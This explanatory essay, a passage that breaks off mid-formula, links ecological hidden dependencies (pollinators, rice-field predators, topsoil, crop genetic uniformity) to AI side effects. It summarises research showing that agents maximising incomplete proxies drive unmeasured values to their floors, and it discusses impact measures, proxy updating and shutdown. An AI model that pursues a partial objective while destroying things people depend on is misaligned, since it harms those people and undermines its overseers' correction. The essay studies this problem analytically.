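# Measuring hidden dependencies that goal-directed AI might destroy as side effects

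## What a hidden dependency is and why a yield figure misses it

A hidden dependency is something that a valued outcome relies on but that does not appear in the measure people use to judge that outcome. Often it is also missing from the model of the world used by the person or machine in charge. Farmers in the twentieth century, for example, raised yields through agricultural intensification, which combined new varieties, fertiliser, pesticide, irrigation and larger, simpler fields. These changes often damaged insects, soils and genetic variety that later harvests, or other people, relied on. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) face a related problem, because a system that pursues the goal its designers specified may damage things they left out of it.

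Tanzanian smallholders' dependence on wild pollinators has been measured well. Crops such as mango, avocado and sunflower yield more when wild bees and other animals pollinate them. Forest is an important habitat for these pollinators, and Tanzania has no rental market for hives that could replace them. In *Naturally available wild pollination services have economic value*, Tibesigwa, Siikamäki and colleagues (2019) matched three rounds of a national farm survey, from 2008 to 2013, with satellite maps of land cover. They measured the share of forest in circles of 100 metres to 3 kilometres around each plot and compared plots over time, allowing for labour, fertiliser, seed, soil and weather. More forest was associated with higher revenue per acre from crops that need pollinators, in every circle except the smallest. They found no such link for crops that don't need pollinators, such as maize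 and rice.

That contrast is much of the evidence that forest helped crops through pollination. If forest had helped by holding moisture or giving shelter, maize should probably have gained as well. The team estimates that forest loss over the five years cut household crop revenue by as much as 29 per cent on average but only 4 per cent at the median, so most households lost little and a minority lost a great deal. The team did not measure pollinators directly and used forest as a proxy for them. A farmer's own records for those years would show a smaller harvest but not the cause.

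### Terms from two fields

Wild pollination is an ecosystem service, a benefit people get from living systems, usually without paying for it. It depends on a stock, a quantity that builds up or runs down over time, such as a bee population, the topsoil in a field or the wasps in a hedge. Barbier (2007), in *Valuing ecosystem services as productive inputs*, points out that using the service does not wear out the ecosystem. A farmer can use all the pollination available this year without reducing next year's. People run the stock down by doing something else, such as clearing the forest for another field, so heavy use of the service is not a sign that the stock is shrinking.

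In AI, an agent is a system that chooses actions over time to reach a goal. Its reward function is the numerical score that its designers build or train it to maximise. That score is nearly always a proxy, which stands in for what people want but leaves part of it out, much as yield per hectare stands in for good farming. A side effect is a change the agent causes that its task did not require and its principal (the person or organisation it works for) did not want. An impact measure is a formula that scores how much an agent changes the world, so that designers can subtract the score from its reward as a penalty.

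A dependency can be missing from the measure, from the model, or from both. One farmer may know that bees matter but have no column for them in the accounts, while another may never have connected the forest with the mangoes. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) traces side effects to gaps in the model. Agents act on models that ignore parts of their environment, and the paper describes some incompleteness as inevitable, whether engineers write the model or a machine learns it. Adding a term to the reward function fixes an omission from the measure, but it doesn't help an agent whose model has no variable to attach the term to.

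### Output, inputs and the unpriced stock

Economists describe a farm with a production function, a rule that gives output for any combination of inputs. The version that matters here is

Y = f(x, S)

where Y is the crop, x is what the farmer applies (insecticide, say) and S is an unpriced stock that also affects the crop, such as the spiders that eat pests. Tibesigwa and colleagues use this form with pollination as the second input. Barbier uses it for fisheries, with S as the area of coastal wetland where young fish grow.

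The trouble starts because x also changes S. The full effect of a little more x is then

dY/dx = ∂f/∂x + (∂f/∂S) × (dS/dx)

The first term on the right is the direct effect, with the stock held fixed. Here, it is the grain saved because insecticide kills pests. The product that follows is the indirect effect, which is the crop's gain from each unit of the stock times the amount of stock that spraying adds or removes. When insecticide kills spiders, dS/dx is negative, so the indirect effect reduces the benefit of spraying. For the rice planthopper, a pest that multiplied after spraying killed its predators, the indirect effect was large enough to defeat the purpose of spraying.

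To illustrate the timing with invented numbers, suppose an extra spraying saves 100 kilograms of grain this season, but kills enough spiders to reduce the harvest by 30 kilograms this season and 40 in each of the next three. The farmer sees a gain of 70 kilograms this season, but over the four seasons the spraying causes a net loss of 50.

An extra unit of S is worth the price of the crop times the extra crop it yields, p × ∂Y/∂S, but its market price is zero because nobody sells it. Barbier argues that decisions about land therefore count only outputs that have a market, so people convert too much natural habitat. *A sustainability scoreboard for crop provision in Europe* explains that standard national accounts also leave out the ecosystem's contribution to growing the crop, although gross domestic product includes the crop itself.

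Still, a zero price alone need not lead to ruin. A farmer who knew f, knew how spraying changes S, and bore all the consequences for long enough would spare the spiders out of self-interest. So would an agent whose reward depended on later harvests and whose model included spiders. For ruin to follow, the person or system doing the damage must also fail to foresee the consequences or escape some of them.

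### Why the stock stays hidden

Some dependencies are hidden because they are physically hard to observe. The Dasgupta Review, economist Partha Dasgupta's study of the economics of biodiversity for the British Treasury, notes that much of nature moves, is silent or lies out of sight in the soil, which makes the effects of people's actions hard to trace. But even a stock in plain view can fail to show up in the yield figure, for any of four reasons.

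The effect may take decades to appear. Power (2010), in *Ecosystem services and agriculture*, reports that converting natural land to farming in temperate regions removes 30 to 50 per cent of the soil's carbon over 50 to 100 years. In the tropics, the loss is 50 to 75 per cent over 20 to 50 years. At the temperate rate, a field loses about half a per cent of its original carbon a year, far less than the percentage by which weather changes an ordinary harvest. By the time the trend is clear, the loss is hard to reverse. Even the best management typically restores the carbon to only 60 to 70 per cent of its level before farming. Economists can also miss delayed losses when they value a natural resource. Barbier contrasts static models, which include only the effect of wetland loss on this year's catch, with dynamic models, which track the decline in the fish population into later years.

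The effect can also fall on someone else. About a fifth of the nitrogen that farmers spread as fertiliser ends up in rivers, lakes and seas, according to Power, where it feeds algal blooms and helps create coastal dead zones. Economists call an unaccounted effect of one party's actions on others an externality. In the notation above, S now belongs in a fishing crew's production function and not in the farmer's, so even a farmer who knew f perfectly would have no reason to stop. Benefits can also go to others, as in Power's example of a farmer who restores habitat on her land and improves pollination and pest control for neighbours who gave up no land. The Royal Society's *The Economics of Biodiversity*, a summary of Dasgupta's work, says that companies invest in farms and plantations because they can sell the products, and that this has eroded the services that people can use without paying.

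A bought input can also mask the loss. Farmers replace predators with insecticide and wild bees with rented hives, a swap that economists call substitution. Barbier's standard form for a fishery shows what it does to the figures:

catch = A × E^a × S^b

Here E is fishing effort, S is wetland area, and A, a and b are positive constants. If half the wetland disappears, the fleet can land the same catch by multiplying its effort by 2^(b/a), which is a doubling when a and b are equal. The catch figure stays flat while the fuel bill rises, so the loss would show up in cost per tonne but not in tonnes landed. The formula probably overstates how well a real fishery could compensate, since it lets extra effort make up for any loss short of the whole wetland.

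Finally, other species may do the work of one that is lost, which ecologists call redundancy. In *Putting a Price on Ecosystem Services*, an essay in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, the economist R. David Simpson gives the example of the southeastern blueberry bee. One bee may visit 50,000 flowers in her lifetime and pollinate 20 dollars' worth of blueberries, yet her death would cost the grower almost nothing as long as other bees were there to visit the same flowers. Simpson rightly concludes that a bee's value is what one more bee adds, and that multiplying the number of bees by 20 dollars is bad economics. But one more bee is nearly worthless only while there are spares, and a grower who loses one pollinator after another sees no change in the crop until few are left.

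None of this proves that an unmeasured stock is important. We would expect a flat yield figure whether S were a masked dependency or did not matter. Simpson, who has studied the subject for more than two decades, thinks that advocates of conservation regularly overstate the case, and cites a review in which fewer than a third of studies of ecosystem services had a sound basis for their findings. The same ambiguity appears globally. The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, an international survey published in 2005, found most ecosystem services in decline while human well-being rose. *Untangling the Environmentalist's Paradox* (Raudsepp-Hearne, Peterson and colleagues, 2010) tested four explanations: that the well-being figures are wrong, that food matters more than the services in decline, that technology has made people less dependent on nature, and that the harm has yet to arrive. It rejected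 the first and found some support for each of the others. The totals don't show whether the harm is delayed, which would mean trouble ahead, or food simply matters more, in which case much of the loss may be bearable.

### Where the two ideas came from

The idea of ecosystem services began as a list of dependencies. *Science for the sustainable use of ecosystem services* (Bennett and Chaplin-Kramer, 2016) traces it to the Study of Critical Environmental Problems, a 1970 report that named pest control, pollination, soil formation, soil retention, nutrient cycling, climate regulation, flood control and fisheries as "environmental services". The biologists Paul and Anne Ehrlich later built on that list and introduced the term "ecosystem services". The list left out crops, timber and recreation, which most people would now name first. Nearly everything on it supported some other good. Economists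 had a different aim, which was to include the unpaid costs of damage in prices. The term became popular in the late 1990s, and Simpson holds that much of its appeal lay in persuading poor countries to protect species that richer countries cared about.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues gave the side-effect problem in AI its present form in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which listed it among five research problems about accidents. In their example, a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase of water that stands in its way. Designers could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but nobody can list everything in a room that a robot might wreck. They argued that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the rest, so an agent may cause major disruption for a tiny gain on its task. They proposed penalising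 "change to the environment" in general, but noted that the result would depend on how the agent represents the world, since a spinning fan might count as constant or as constantly changing. They credited earlier, informal discussion of "low impact agents", and described side effects as a proxy for negative externalities, which are what people really want to avoid.

The vase is still the standard example, but it is slightly misleading. People care about a vase for its own sake, and when it breaks they can see what they have lost. Few people would mourn a parasitic wasp, which matters because a harvest relies on it. Economists similarly distinguish existence value, which people attach to a mangrove forest because it is there, from indirect use value, which the forest has because it shelters young fish that somebody later catches. One thing can have both, as mangroves do for coastal villagers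 in Micronesia in a survey that Barbier cites. Hidden dependencies have indirect use value, which makes them harder to protect by asking people what they care about. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, told the podcast AXRP in 2021 that an impact measure probably cannot be useful without some information about human preferences. For instance, whether it matters that a robot tips a bucket of water into a swimming pool depends on whether the water was special to somebody. But people may not know that they depend on a wasp or a soil fungus, so a faithful record of their preferences could leave it out.

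The Tanzanian study shows why it is hard to measure a dependency before destroying it. Its method compares plots over time, so it needs forest cover to change, and in those years the forest around the plots was mostly shrinking. The economists were able to learn what the trees were worth to the mango growers because some of the trees had been lost.

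## How raising yields destroyed what yields relied on

Indonesia likewise learned the value of the spiders in its rice fields after insecticide had killed many of them. From the 1960s, its government took part in the Green Revolution, which spread high-yielding wheat and rice, and the fertiliser and irrigation they needed, through much of the developing world. *The Rise and Demise of Integrated Pest Management in Rice in Indonesia* (Thorburn, 2015) reports that average rice yields rose from about 2 tonnes per hectare to 4.5, the highest in tropical Asia. Indonesia, once the world's largest rice importer, became self-sufficient in 1984. Within two years, the brown planthopper, an insect not considered a pest before the programme began, was threatening that self-sufficiency.

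Farmers who wanted seed from the government on credit had to take fertiliser and insecticide with it. Some 14,000 field workers visited villages every fortnight with instructions. In some areas, village officials cut down the crops of farmers who had not planted the latest varieties. According to *Rice IPM in Asia*, a chapter from the United Nations Food and Agriculture Organization, farmers applied insecticide to the nursery bed, at transplanting, about 40 days later and as the grain formed, whether or not there were pests. (IPM is integrated pest management, which relies on natural enemies and close observation and uses insecticide only when a crop needs it.) By the mid-1980s the government was spending over 150 million dollars a year on pesticide subsidies, three times as much as in the 1970s. Because farmers adopted everything at once, officials could credit insecticide with gains that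 came from seed, fertiliser and water.

### How a rice field feeds its predators

The brown planthopper is two or three millimetres long and sucks sap from the rice stem. A heavy attack turns the plant brown and kills it, damage that farmers call hopperburn. The female lays 200 to 400 eggs inside the leaf sheath, the part of the leaf that wraps around the stem, where spray does not reach them. The life cycle takes 22 days.

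In an unsprayed field, predators usually keep planthoppers scarce because they are already there when the planthoppers arrive. When a farmer floods the field, old stubble and algae feed bacteria and plankton, which feed the larvae of midges and mosquitoes. Other small insects eat the decaying matter directly. These harmless insects peak about 30 days after transplanting, and midge larvae can number thousands per square metre. Spiders, water striders, damselflies and beetles multiply by eating them. In southern China, midges made up as much as 80 per cent of the spiders' diet early in the season. When planthoppers fly in, a small bug called *Cyrtorhinus* finds their eggs by tapping the stems with its antennae, water striders catch the newly hatched young, and a single wolf spider can eat 20 planthoppers a day.

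Early spraying breaks this sequence. It kills the predators while the leaf sheath protects the planthopper's eggs, so the young hatch into a field with few predators. Planthoppers also return to a sprayed field faster than their enemies do.

Irrigated rice fields on Java had many kinds of predators, but this redundancy gave little protection against broad-spectrum insecticides. Over four years, the entomologist W. H. Settle and his colleagues, who worked with the FAO, found 765 species of insects, spiders and their relatives in the fields. Of these, 306 were predators and 187 were parasitoids, whose young grow in or on another insect and kill it. Only 127 ate plants. Losing any one predator species would probably have changed little, but a broad-spectrum insecticide kills many species at once.

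Crop scientists' models left most of this out. Many researchers assumed that all midges fed on roots and were therefore pests, so they classed the insects at the base of the predators' food supply as harmful. Official spraying thresholds depended only on the number of planthoppers per hill of rice, five in Japan and 20 adults in the Philippines, and not on the number of spiders. The International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) had bred many of the new varieties. In 1986, years after ecologists had traced the outbreaks to insecticide, it published a field guide for advisers with 211 pages on pests and 20 on their natural enemies.

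### What the field experiments found

Much of the evidence against spraying came from the ecologist Peter Kenmore, who studied planthoppers in the Philippines and later worked on the FAO's rice programme. *How Rice Farmers Clean Up the Environment, Conserve Biodiversity, Raise More Food* (Kenmore, 1991) reports counts of planthoppers at each stage of life. In unsprayed fields where large numbers had flown in, a quarter of the eggs hatched and 7 per cent of the young reached adulthood, so fewer than two eggs in a hundred produced an adult. Even when more than a thousand breeding adults arrived per square metre, their numbers fell again and the yield did not drop. Insecticide raised survival more than tenfold. A tenfold increase in each generation compounds to a hundredfold after two, and a rice crop stands long enough for three, which fits Kenmore's report of densities hundreds of times higher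 within a single crop.

Comparing sprayed and unsprayed fields shows that spraying causes outbreaks, but not how. A 1991 trial in Vietnam's Mekong Delta came closer to establishing this by following each stage of the planthopper and its enemies through the season. Some fields got insecticide, some got extra fertiliser, and some got neither. Extra fertiliser made the rice better food and drew a burst of planthopper eggs, but *Cyrtorhinus* ate them. Only the sprayed fields had a serious outbreak. In those fields, *Cyrtorhinus* was missing when the eggs appeared, water striders were scarce when the young hatched, and spiders had almost gone by the time the planthoppers were large.

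Researchers in China tested the first link in the chain with a removal experiment. They treated plots with a bacterial insecticide that kills midge and mosquito larvae and little else, then compared them with untreated plots. The treated plots had fewer predators early in the season, because there was less food for them, and more pests later. This is strong evidence because the insecticide did not directly harm the predators or the planthoppers and removed only insects that nobody valued. Settle's team tried the reverse on Java, comparing plots with high and low amounts of organic matter over the first 40 days. The richer plots had significantly more harmless insects and more predators. In a West Java field in 1992, farmers sprayed one of two plots early in the season, and planthoppers later surged there. Two plots would prove little alone, but the result is consistent with the other findings.

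Insecticides probably help the planthopper in other ways besides killing its predators. In field tests from 1978 to 1980, Heinrichs, Reissig and colleagues (1982), in *Rates and effect of resurgence-inducing insecticides on populations of Nilaparvata lugens*, found that carbofuran, decamethrin, methyl parathion and diazinon all caused planthoppers to rebound, while ethylan controlled them. Horgan and Peñalver-Cruz (2022), in *Compatibility of Insecticides with Rice Resistance to Planthoppers*, found that carbofuran reduced planthoppers on potted rice in a screenhouse that kept natural enemies out. We would expect these opposite results if carbofuran caused the rebound in the field by killing predators, although the two studies used different insect populations and conditions.

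Deltamethrin, the newer name for decamethrin, had a different effect. After three applications, there were more planthoppers on a resistant variety than on a susceptible one, and predators could not explain the difference because none were present. Some insecticides appear to make surviving planthoppers breed faster or make the plant more nourishing. Part of the rebound that ecologists measured in sprayed fields may therefore have been unrelated to the loss of spiders.

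### How resistant varieties hid the damage

In 1970, when modern varieties covered only a tenth of Indonesia's rice land, surveys in West Java began to find ten times as many planthoppers where farmers sprayed as where they didn't. The government responded to growing losses with more insecticide, and in 1976 it sprayed some from aircraft. In 1977 planthoppers destroyed over a million tonnes of rice, enough to feed more than 2.5 million people.

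Officials then distributed IR26, a variety that planthoppers found distasteful. Within three seasons, the insects in most of East and Central Java could feed on it. From 1980 the government spread IR36, which carried a different resistance gene, and Indonesian breeders put the same gene into two tastier varieties, Cisadane and Krueng Aceh. Planthoppers caused little trouble for almost four years, during which the country reached self-sufficiency. Spraying continued to increase. Predators such as spiders were presumably scarce in heavily sprayed fields all along, but the rice's bred-in resistance substituted for them by keeping planthoppers under control.

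Spraying also made the substitute, resistant rice, less effective. A few planthoppers in any population can feed well on a resistant plant. Predators kill most of these planthoppers in an unsprayed field, but in a sprayed field the planthoppers multiply and soon dominate. Kenmore assembled Philippine data on how much protection IR36's gene gave under insecticide. In 1979, susceptible plants carried 270 times as many planthoppers as plants with the gene, and by 1986 only twice as many. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different studies and the later one found few planthoppers on any variety. But Reissig, Heinrichs and Valencia had already reported in *Insecticide-induced resurgence of the brown planthopper, Nilaparvata lugens, on rice varieties* (1982) that planthopper numbers rose after spraying on both susceptible and resistant varieties.

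In 1985 and 1986 the resistance failed on Java, and planthoppers destroyed an estimated 275,000 hectares of rice in two seasons. (Thorburn says the varieties that failed were descended from IR64. Kenmore says they were Cisadane and Krueng Aceh, and that IR64 replaced them, which fits the dates better.) Indonesia harvested roughly ten million hectares of rice a year, so the losses were less than 3 per cent of the national harvest, but they fell mostly on Java's main rice-growing areas and were increasing.

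### How the damage reports shrank

The ministry recorded pest damage, though not spiders. Pest observers sampled the fields, and officials combined their reports at the sub-district, district, provincial and national levels. A severe outbreak embarrassed an official's superior, so officials lowered the estimate at each level. Indonesians called this habit *asal bapak senang*, "as long as Father is pleased". As a result, the outbreaks went largely unreported until farmers from President Suharto's home village appealed to his brother, and the national planning agency sent its own investigators.

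Thorburn calls this a popular story among supporters of integrated pest management, and it may have been embellished in retelling. But the habit it describes was real. Thorburn found officials still reluctant to report bad news more than two decades later, so he doubts the ministry's recent outbreak figures.

### The ban and the field schools

In October 1986 scientists took matchboxes of insects and spiders into President Suharto's office to explain how the predators worked. Suharto's instruction, which Kenmore dates to November, banned 57 insecticide formulations from rice, more than doubled the number of pest observers and ordered farmers in affected areas to plant resistant varieties. The government also phased out its 85 per cent pesticide subsidy over two years. Farmers cut spraying from more than four applications a season to fewer than 2.5. By 1990 pesticide production had fallen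 by more than half and rice production had risen by over 12 per cent.

Kenmore treats this as a national experiment, with Thailand, Vietnam, Malaysia and Sri Lanka as the untreated controls, and points out that Thailand had its largest planthopper outbreak on record in 1989 and 1990. The comparison is weaker than he suggests because Indonesia changed its rice varieties along with its insecticides, so the ban cannot account for the whole decline in planthoppers. Kenmore was also describing a programme he had helped to run. Still, farmers halved their spraying while the harvest grew, which is hard to reconcile with the belief that modern rice depended on heavy insecticide use.

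The first attempt to teach farmers the new approach failed. Trainers took six-day crash courses, the budget ran out in seven months, and fewer than a quarter of the farmers they reached entered a rice field during training. In 1989 the planning agency and the FAO started again with farmer field schools. About 25 farmers met every week through a growing season and often compared two plots. They sprayed one on the ministry's schedule and decided how to manage the other after counting its pests and predators. They also put netting over rice plants to see which insects ate which.

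Farmers who attended the schools cut their spraying from 2.8 applications a season to less than one, and most stopped altogether. Their yields were slightly higher than other farmers', and their returns were higher and steadier. The gap was wider in a survey in Sri Lanka during an outbreak in 1989–90. Planthoppers affected 19 per cent of the land of farmers with similar training and 49 per cent of other farmers' land, and the trained farmers harvested about a third more per hectare. Farmers who sign up for training may be better farmers to begin with, so these comparisons probably overstate the schools' effect. That difference less easily explains how the farmers cut their spraying without a drop in yield.

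More than a million of Indonesia's 44 million rice farmers and farm workers had attended by 1999, when the programme ended. The government then lifted restrictions on pesticide imports, whose value rose about sixfold between 2000 and 2012, and companies gave away T-shirts, televisions and trips to Mecca to sell their products. On Java, the area that planthoppers infested grew from 24,000 hectares in 2008 to 224,000 in 2011, and they destroyed the crop on 36,000 of those. Thorburn believes the real losses approached or exceeded those of 1985–86, although the official count is far lower. The government's promotion of hybrid rice that planthoppers attack readily and the very wet weather of 2010 and 2011 probably contributed too, along with the increased spraying. Infestation dropped sharply in 2012, with drier weather and new resistant varieties, but doubled the next year.

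The ministry's way of measuring success helped bring the problem back. Its targets were for production, and the directorate that handed out seed and chemicals could easily link its work to them. The crop protection directorate, which ran the original field schools, had a harder time proving that its work had prevented a planthopper outbreak. By 2010 the ministry was running a shorter course, built around packages of inputs, on 2.4 million hectares of rice, but only about 560 of the old field schools a year. Rice farmers across Asia still rely mainly on insecticide to control insects, according to Veres, Wyckhuys and colleagues (2020), in *An update of the Worldwide Integrated Assessment (WIA) on systemic pesticides*.

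### Topsoil in the US Corn Belt

Indonesia's planthoppers exposed the damage within about fifteen years. Farmers in the US Corn Belt, the Midwest's maize and soybean region, have been losing topsoil for more than a century without any comparable shock. The most important part of that soil is the A-horizon, the dark upper layer whose organic matter holds water and nutrients. Few people measured it before settlers ploughed the prairie, so later researchers had little to compare their measurements with.

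Thaler, Larsen and Yu (2021), in *The extent of soil loss across the US Corn Belt*, estimated the loss without the missing records. They used satellite images to find where ploughed fields had lost their dark top layer, the A-horizon. These places were mostly on rounded hilltops, so they worked out how the loss varied with the curve of the ground and used detailed elevation maps to extend the estimate to the whole region. They estimated that about 35 per cent of the cultivated land, plus or minus 11 percentage points, had lost its A-horizon. UMass Amherst, the researchers' university, puts the area at nearly 30 million acres, or 12 million hectares. On one farm, a reporter for Smithsonian Magazine saw feet of dark soil in a surviving patch of prairie and a few inches in the next field.

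The pattern on the hilltops suggests that ploughing caused the erosion, because a plough drags soil downhill each time it passes. Thaler and colleagues note that the models behind national estimates of soil loss do not simulate erosion by ploughing. Officials who relied on these models therefore missed one of the main causes of erosion and substantially underestimated the damage.

The team estimates that the lost topsoil reduces crop yields by about 6 per cent. Better hybrids, fertiliser and machinery have raised American maize yields more than fourfold over the past 70 years, so a slow loss of 6 per cent is easy to miss. Fertiliser can replace many of the nutrients in the lost soil, but not the soil's ability to hold water through a dry spell. It is hard to say how much of the loss fertiliser has offset, because the hybrids were improving at the same time.

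Growing the same variety every year helps separate the decline of the paddy from the gains of new breeding. IRRI did this with IR8, its first successful high-yielding rice, growing it alongside the best new variety of each year. Between 1966 and 1987, the yield of the best new variety fell by a little over 1 per cent a year, while IR8's fell by more than 5 per cent a year. A yield record that switched to the best variety each year would have hidden most of the decline. IR8's decline may be due to pests that had adapted to it as well as exhausted soil, so it isn't a pure measure of the land.

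### The 1970 corn blight

Harvests also depend on genetic variety, but a crop can lose most of it with no effect on yields for years. To make hybrid maize seed, growers plant two parent lines side by side and must stop one from pollinating itself. For decades they paid workers to pull off its tassels by hand. In the 1950s and 1960s, seed companies replaced much of this labour with a line from Texas that produced no fertile pollen. The trait passes from mother to offspring through the cytoplasm, outside the nucleus, and by 1970 at least 80 per cent of American maize carried the Texas cytoplasm.

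A new strain of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight spread north that year. Its toxin harmed plants with the Texas cytoplasm but barely affected others. Biologists later found that one gene caused both the sterility that seed companies wanted and the sensitivity to the toxin. The United States lost about 15 per cent of its maize crop, and some southern farmers lost nearly everything. Seed companies went back to ordinary cytoplasm and pulling tassels by hand, and the epidemic was over within about two years.

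Philippine researchers had reported in the early 1960s that maize with this cytoplasm was unusually prone to the blight, but American seed companies kept using it. They saw no reason in their yields to stop. Variety limits the damage a new strain can do, but before this one arrived, a uniform field yielded as well as a mixed one and cost less to seed.

Indonesia's rice had become uniform too. Three quarters of its high-yielding varieties traced back to the same maternal parent, and nearly all the short-stemmed varieties shared one dwarfing gene. Replacing the variety Cisadane with IR64 then removed a protection that planners had overlooked. In early 1990 the white stemborer, a moth whose larvae tunnel into rice stems, damaged 13,000 hectares in West Java. The larvae survived less than half as often on Cisadane as on IR64 at the crop's most vulnerable stage.

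### What intensification achieved

These losses came alongside enormous gains. Since the Second World War, the world's rice harvest has more than tripled, as average yields almost doubled and the planted area grew by two thirds. At its earlier yield of 2 tonnes per hectare, Indonesia would have needed more than twice as much land to grow its 1984 harvest, much of it probably cleared from forest. Admirers credit the Green Revolution with preventing a billion deaths from famine. Nobody can check that number, because we don't know what farmers and governments would have done without the new seed, but Indonesia went from being the largest importer of rice to feeding itself within a generation.

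In rice, at least, much of the damage came from insecticides, which added little to the harvest. Thorburn cites research in which doubling or trebling nitrogen fertiliser raised yields significantly, while more insecticide brought no measurable gain. *Establishing next-generation pest control services in rice fields* (Ali, Bari and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar result from a trial at two research stations in Bangladesh. The trial compared plots sprayed every 15 days with unsprayed plots, and with unsprayed plots that had marigolds, sesame and other nectar-rich flowers on the surrounding banks. At the main station, parasitoids attacked the fewest pest eggs in the sprayed plots and the most in the plots with flowers, but yields did not differ significantly between the three. The trial would have needed a serious outbreak to show the value of the pests' natural enemies, and in ordinary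 seasons a farmer looking only at the harvest could not have told whether spraying had reduced their numbers.

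## Why maximising a partial measure runs down what it leaves out

Indonesia's agriculture ministry saw spraying as a way to get more rice, and did not intend the loss of spiders that followed. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) gives a mathematical model of how such losses happen without malice. In the model, an agent destroys things that people value because its goal omits them and resources are limited.

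### The model and its main result

The model describes the world by L attributes. People want more of each, so the true value of a state, U, rises whenever any attribute rises. A constraint function, C, also rises with every attribute, and only states with C ≤ 0 are possible, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a floor, the lowest level it can reach. The designers cannot write down everything they care about, so they give the agent a proxy that depends on only J of the attributes, where J < L. The agent then changes the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

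If the world settles at that point, every omitted attribute is at its floor. The proof takes four steps:

1. Suppose the proxy is at its maximum, but some omitted attribute k is still above its floor.
2. Lower k slightly. The proxy stays the same because it does not depend on k. The cost C falls, which leaves some slack in the constraint.
3. Use the slack to raise an attribute that the proxy does include. A small enough increase will fit, because C has no sudden jumps.
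4. The proxy is now above its supposed maximum, which is impossible. So k must have been at its floor.

The argument works however much people value k and however little the proxy gains from its loss.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a company that recommends content to users. It cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100 because users have limited attention. True value is highest, at 20, when each of the four is 5. If the company rewards its system only for revenue plus engagement, and none of the four can fall below zero, the system will raise those two to about 7.1 each and reduce the others to zero, for a total of about 14.1. The researchers simulated rewarding every possible pair of attributes, and true value eventually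 fell below its starting level each time.

An attribute can reach its floor without disaster if the floor is comfortable or gains elsewhere outweigh the loss. Their second theorem gives the conditions for disaster. For any level of value u, consider the set of states that satisfy C ≤ 0 and are worth at least u. If this set is compact (closed and bounded), moving far enough in any direction will either break the constraint or bring value below u. By the theorem, the set is compact for every u if and only if incomplete proxies are dangerous in this sense: for any u, however low, and any omitted attribute, maximising the proxy eventually brings true value down to u or less if the attribute's floor is low enough.

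When the set is compact, the usual reason is diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the true value that a little more of it adds, divided by what it adds to the cost. The theorem applies if sensitivity falls towards zero as an attribute grows and some technical conditions hold. The agent keeps increasing attributes that people already have plenty of by reducing attributes that are getting scarce.

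### Changing the measure along the way

The simplest remedy in the model is to make the agent hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in the proxy is a gain in true value. This is the theoretical case for impact measures, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that it is hard to make an agent protect a large and unknown set of attributes.

They also let people replace the proxy at regular intervals or switch the agent off. This does not help against a wasteful agent, which could destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before the first check, so the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. The remaining results therefore assume an efficient agent, which reduces omitted attributes only as far as doing so improves the proxy. People can then build the proxy from the J currently most sensitive attributes, where J is the number a proxy can hold.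 Close to the current state, any improvement in that proxy is a real improvement, but people must choose a new proxy before the agent moves too far away. Gains are guaranteed until the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive. If the agent also holds omitted attributes constant, people can put the most and least sensitive attributes in each proxy, and the process converges on the best possible state.

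In Indonesia, this would have meant adding spiders to the ministry's targets as they became scarce. But the ministry would have needed to know how much one more spider was worth. The philosopher Neth makes this objection in general terms in *Against Proxy Optimization*. To choose the right proxy at each step, people need to measure every attribute and its effect on true value, and people who could do that would hardly need a proxy.

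Flo, who reviewed the paper for the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly research digest, found it interesting that people must update the proxy often even if every change to the world is reversible. Some changes on a farm are irreversible, so a late update may be useless.

### When is the result worse than doing nothing?

Neth accepts the proof that omitted attributes fall to their floors, but doubts that compactness explains the harm. His example has two attributes, x and y, which could be happiness and beauty. Neither can go below zero, and the constraint is

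2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

True value is x + y and the proxy is x alone. The agent reduces y to its floor of zero, which allows x to reach about 4.25, so true value ends at about 4.25 wherever the agent began. That is a fall from 6 if it began at (3,3) and a rise from 4 if it began at (2,2). Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't explain why one is harmful and the other beneficial. The theorem guarantees harm only when the floor is low enough, and zero is not low enough here. With a floor of −1 for y, true value would end at about 3.3, lower than at either starting point.

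Even from (2,2), the agent raises x too far. It could raise x to 4 while leaving y at 2, for a total true value of 6. Beyond that point, each small gain in x lowers y by more than x rises, and true value falls to 4.25. Someone who compared only the starting value of 4 with the final 4.25 would record a modest success.

Neth also objects that compactness fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. Passing x + y through an S-shaped function that always lies between 0 and 1 changes neither the ranking of states nor what the agent does to the world, but compactness no longer holds.

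He proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance requires that in every state where true value is highest, at least one omitted attribute is above its floor. Maximising the proxy then cannot produce the best outcome. Actual Balance requires that some omitted attribute is above its floor today, and that every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. Since the agent ends with all omitted attributes at their floors, it must leave people worse off than they are today. The point (3,3) meets this condition, because no state with y at zero is worth more than about 4.25, but (2,2) does not. Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states from worse to better, so it makes sense even to people who doubt that value comes in units.

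Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, but it is still the more useful condition because it replaces a question about the shape of a set with one that people can investigate, namely whether losing something entirely would leave us worse off than now, whatever we gained in exchange. The outbreaks suggest that losing the predators in Javanese rice fields would leave us worse off, while losing one of many bee species that visit the same flowers probably would not.

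Both analyses concern an agent that fully maximises its proxy, and neither predicts how long that takes. Rohin Shah wrote in his Alignment Newsletter that such an agent is not a great model of what AI systems will be like by default. If Shah is right, the theorems describe the end point of optimisation, and a real system may stop well short of it.

### How much a safe measure would have to contain

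Designers might hope to avoid the problem by writing a much more complete proxy. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculate a minimum for how much information it would need. Their agent understands its environment and picks whatever course of action leads to the outcome that the proxy scores highest. The designers have to write the proxy without knowing which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. The amount of information about their preferences that the proxy must contain, in bits, is at least

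(1/p) × D

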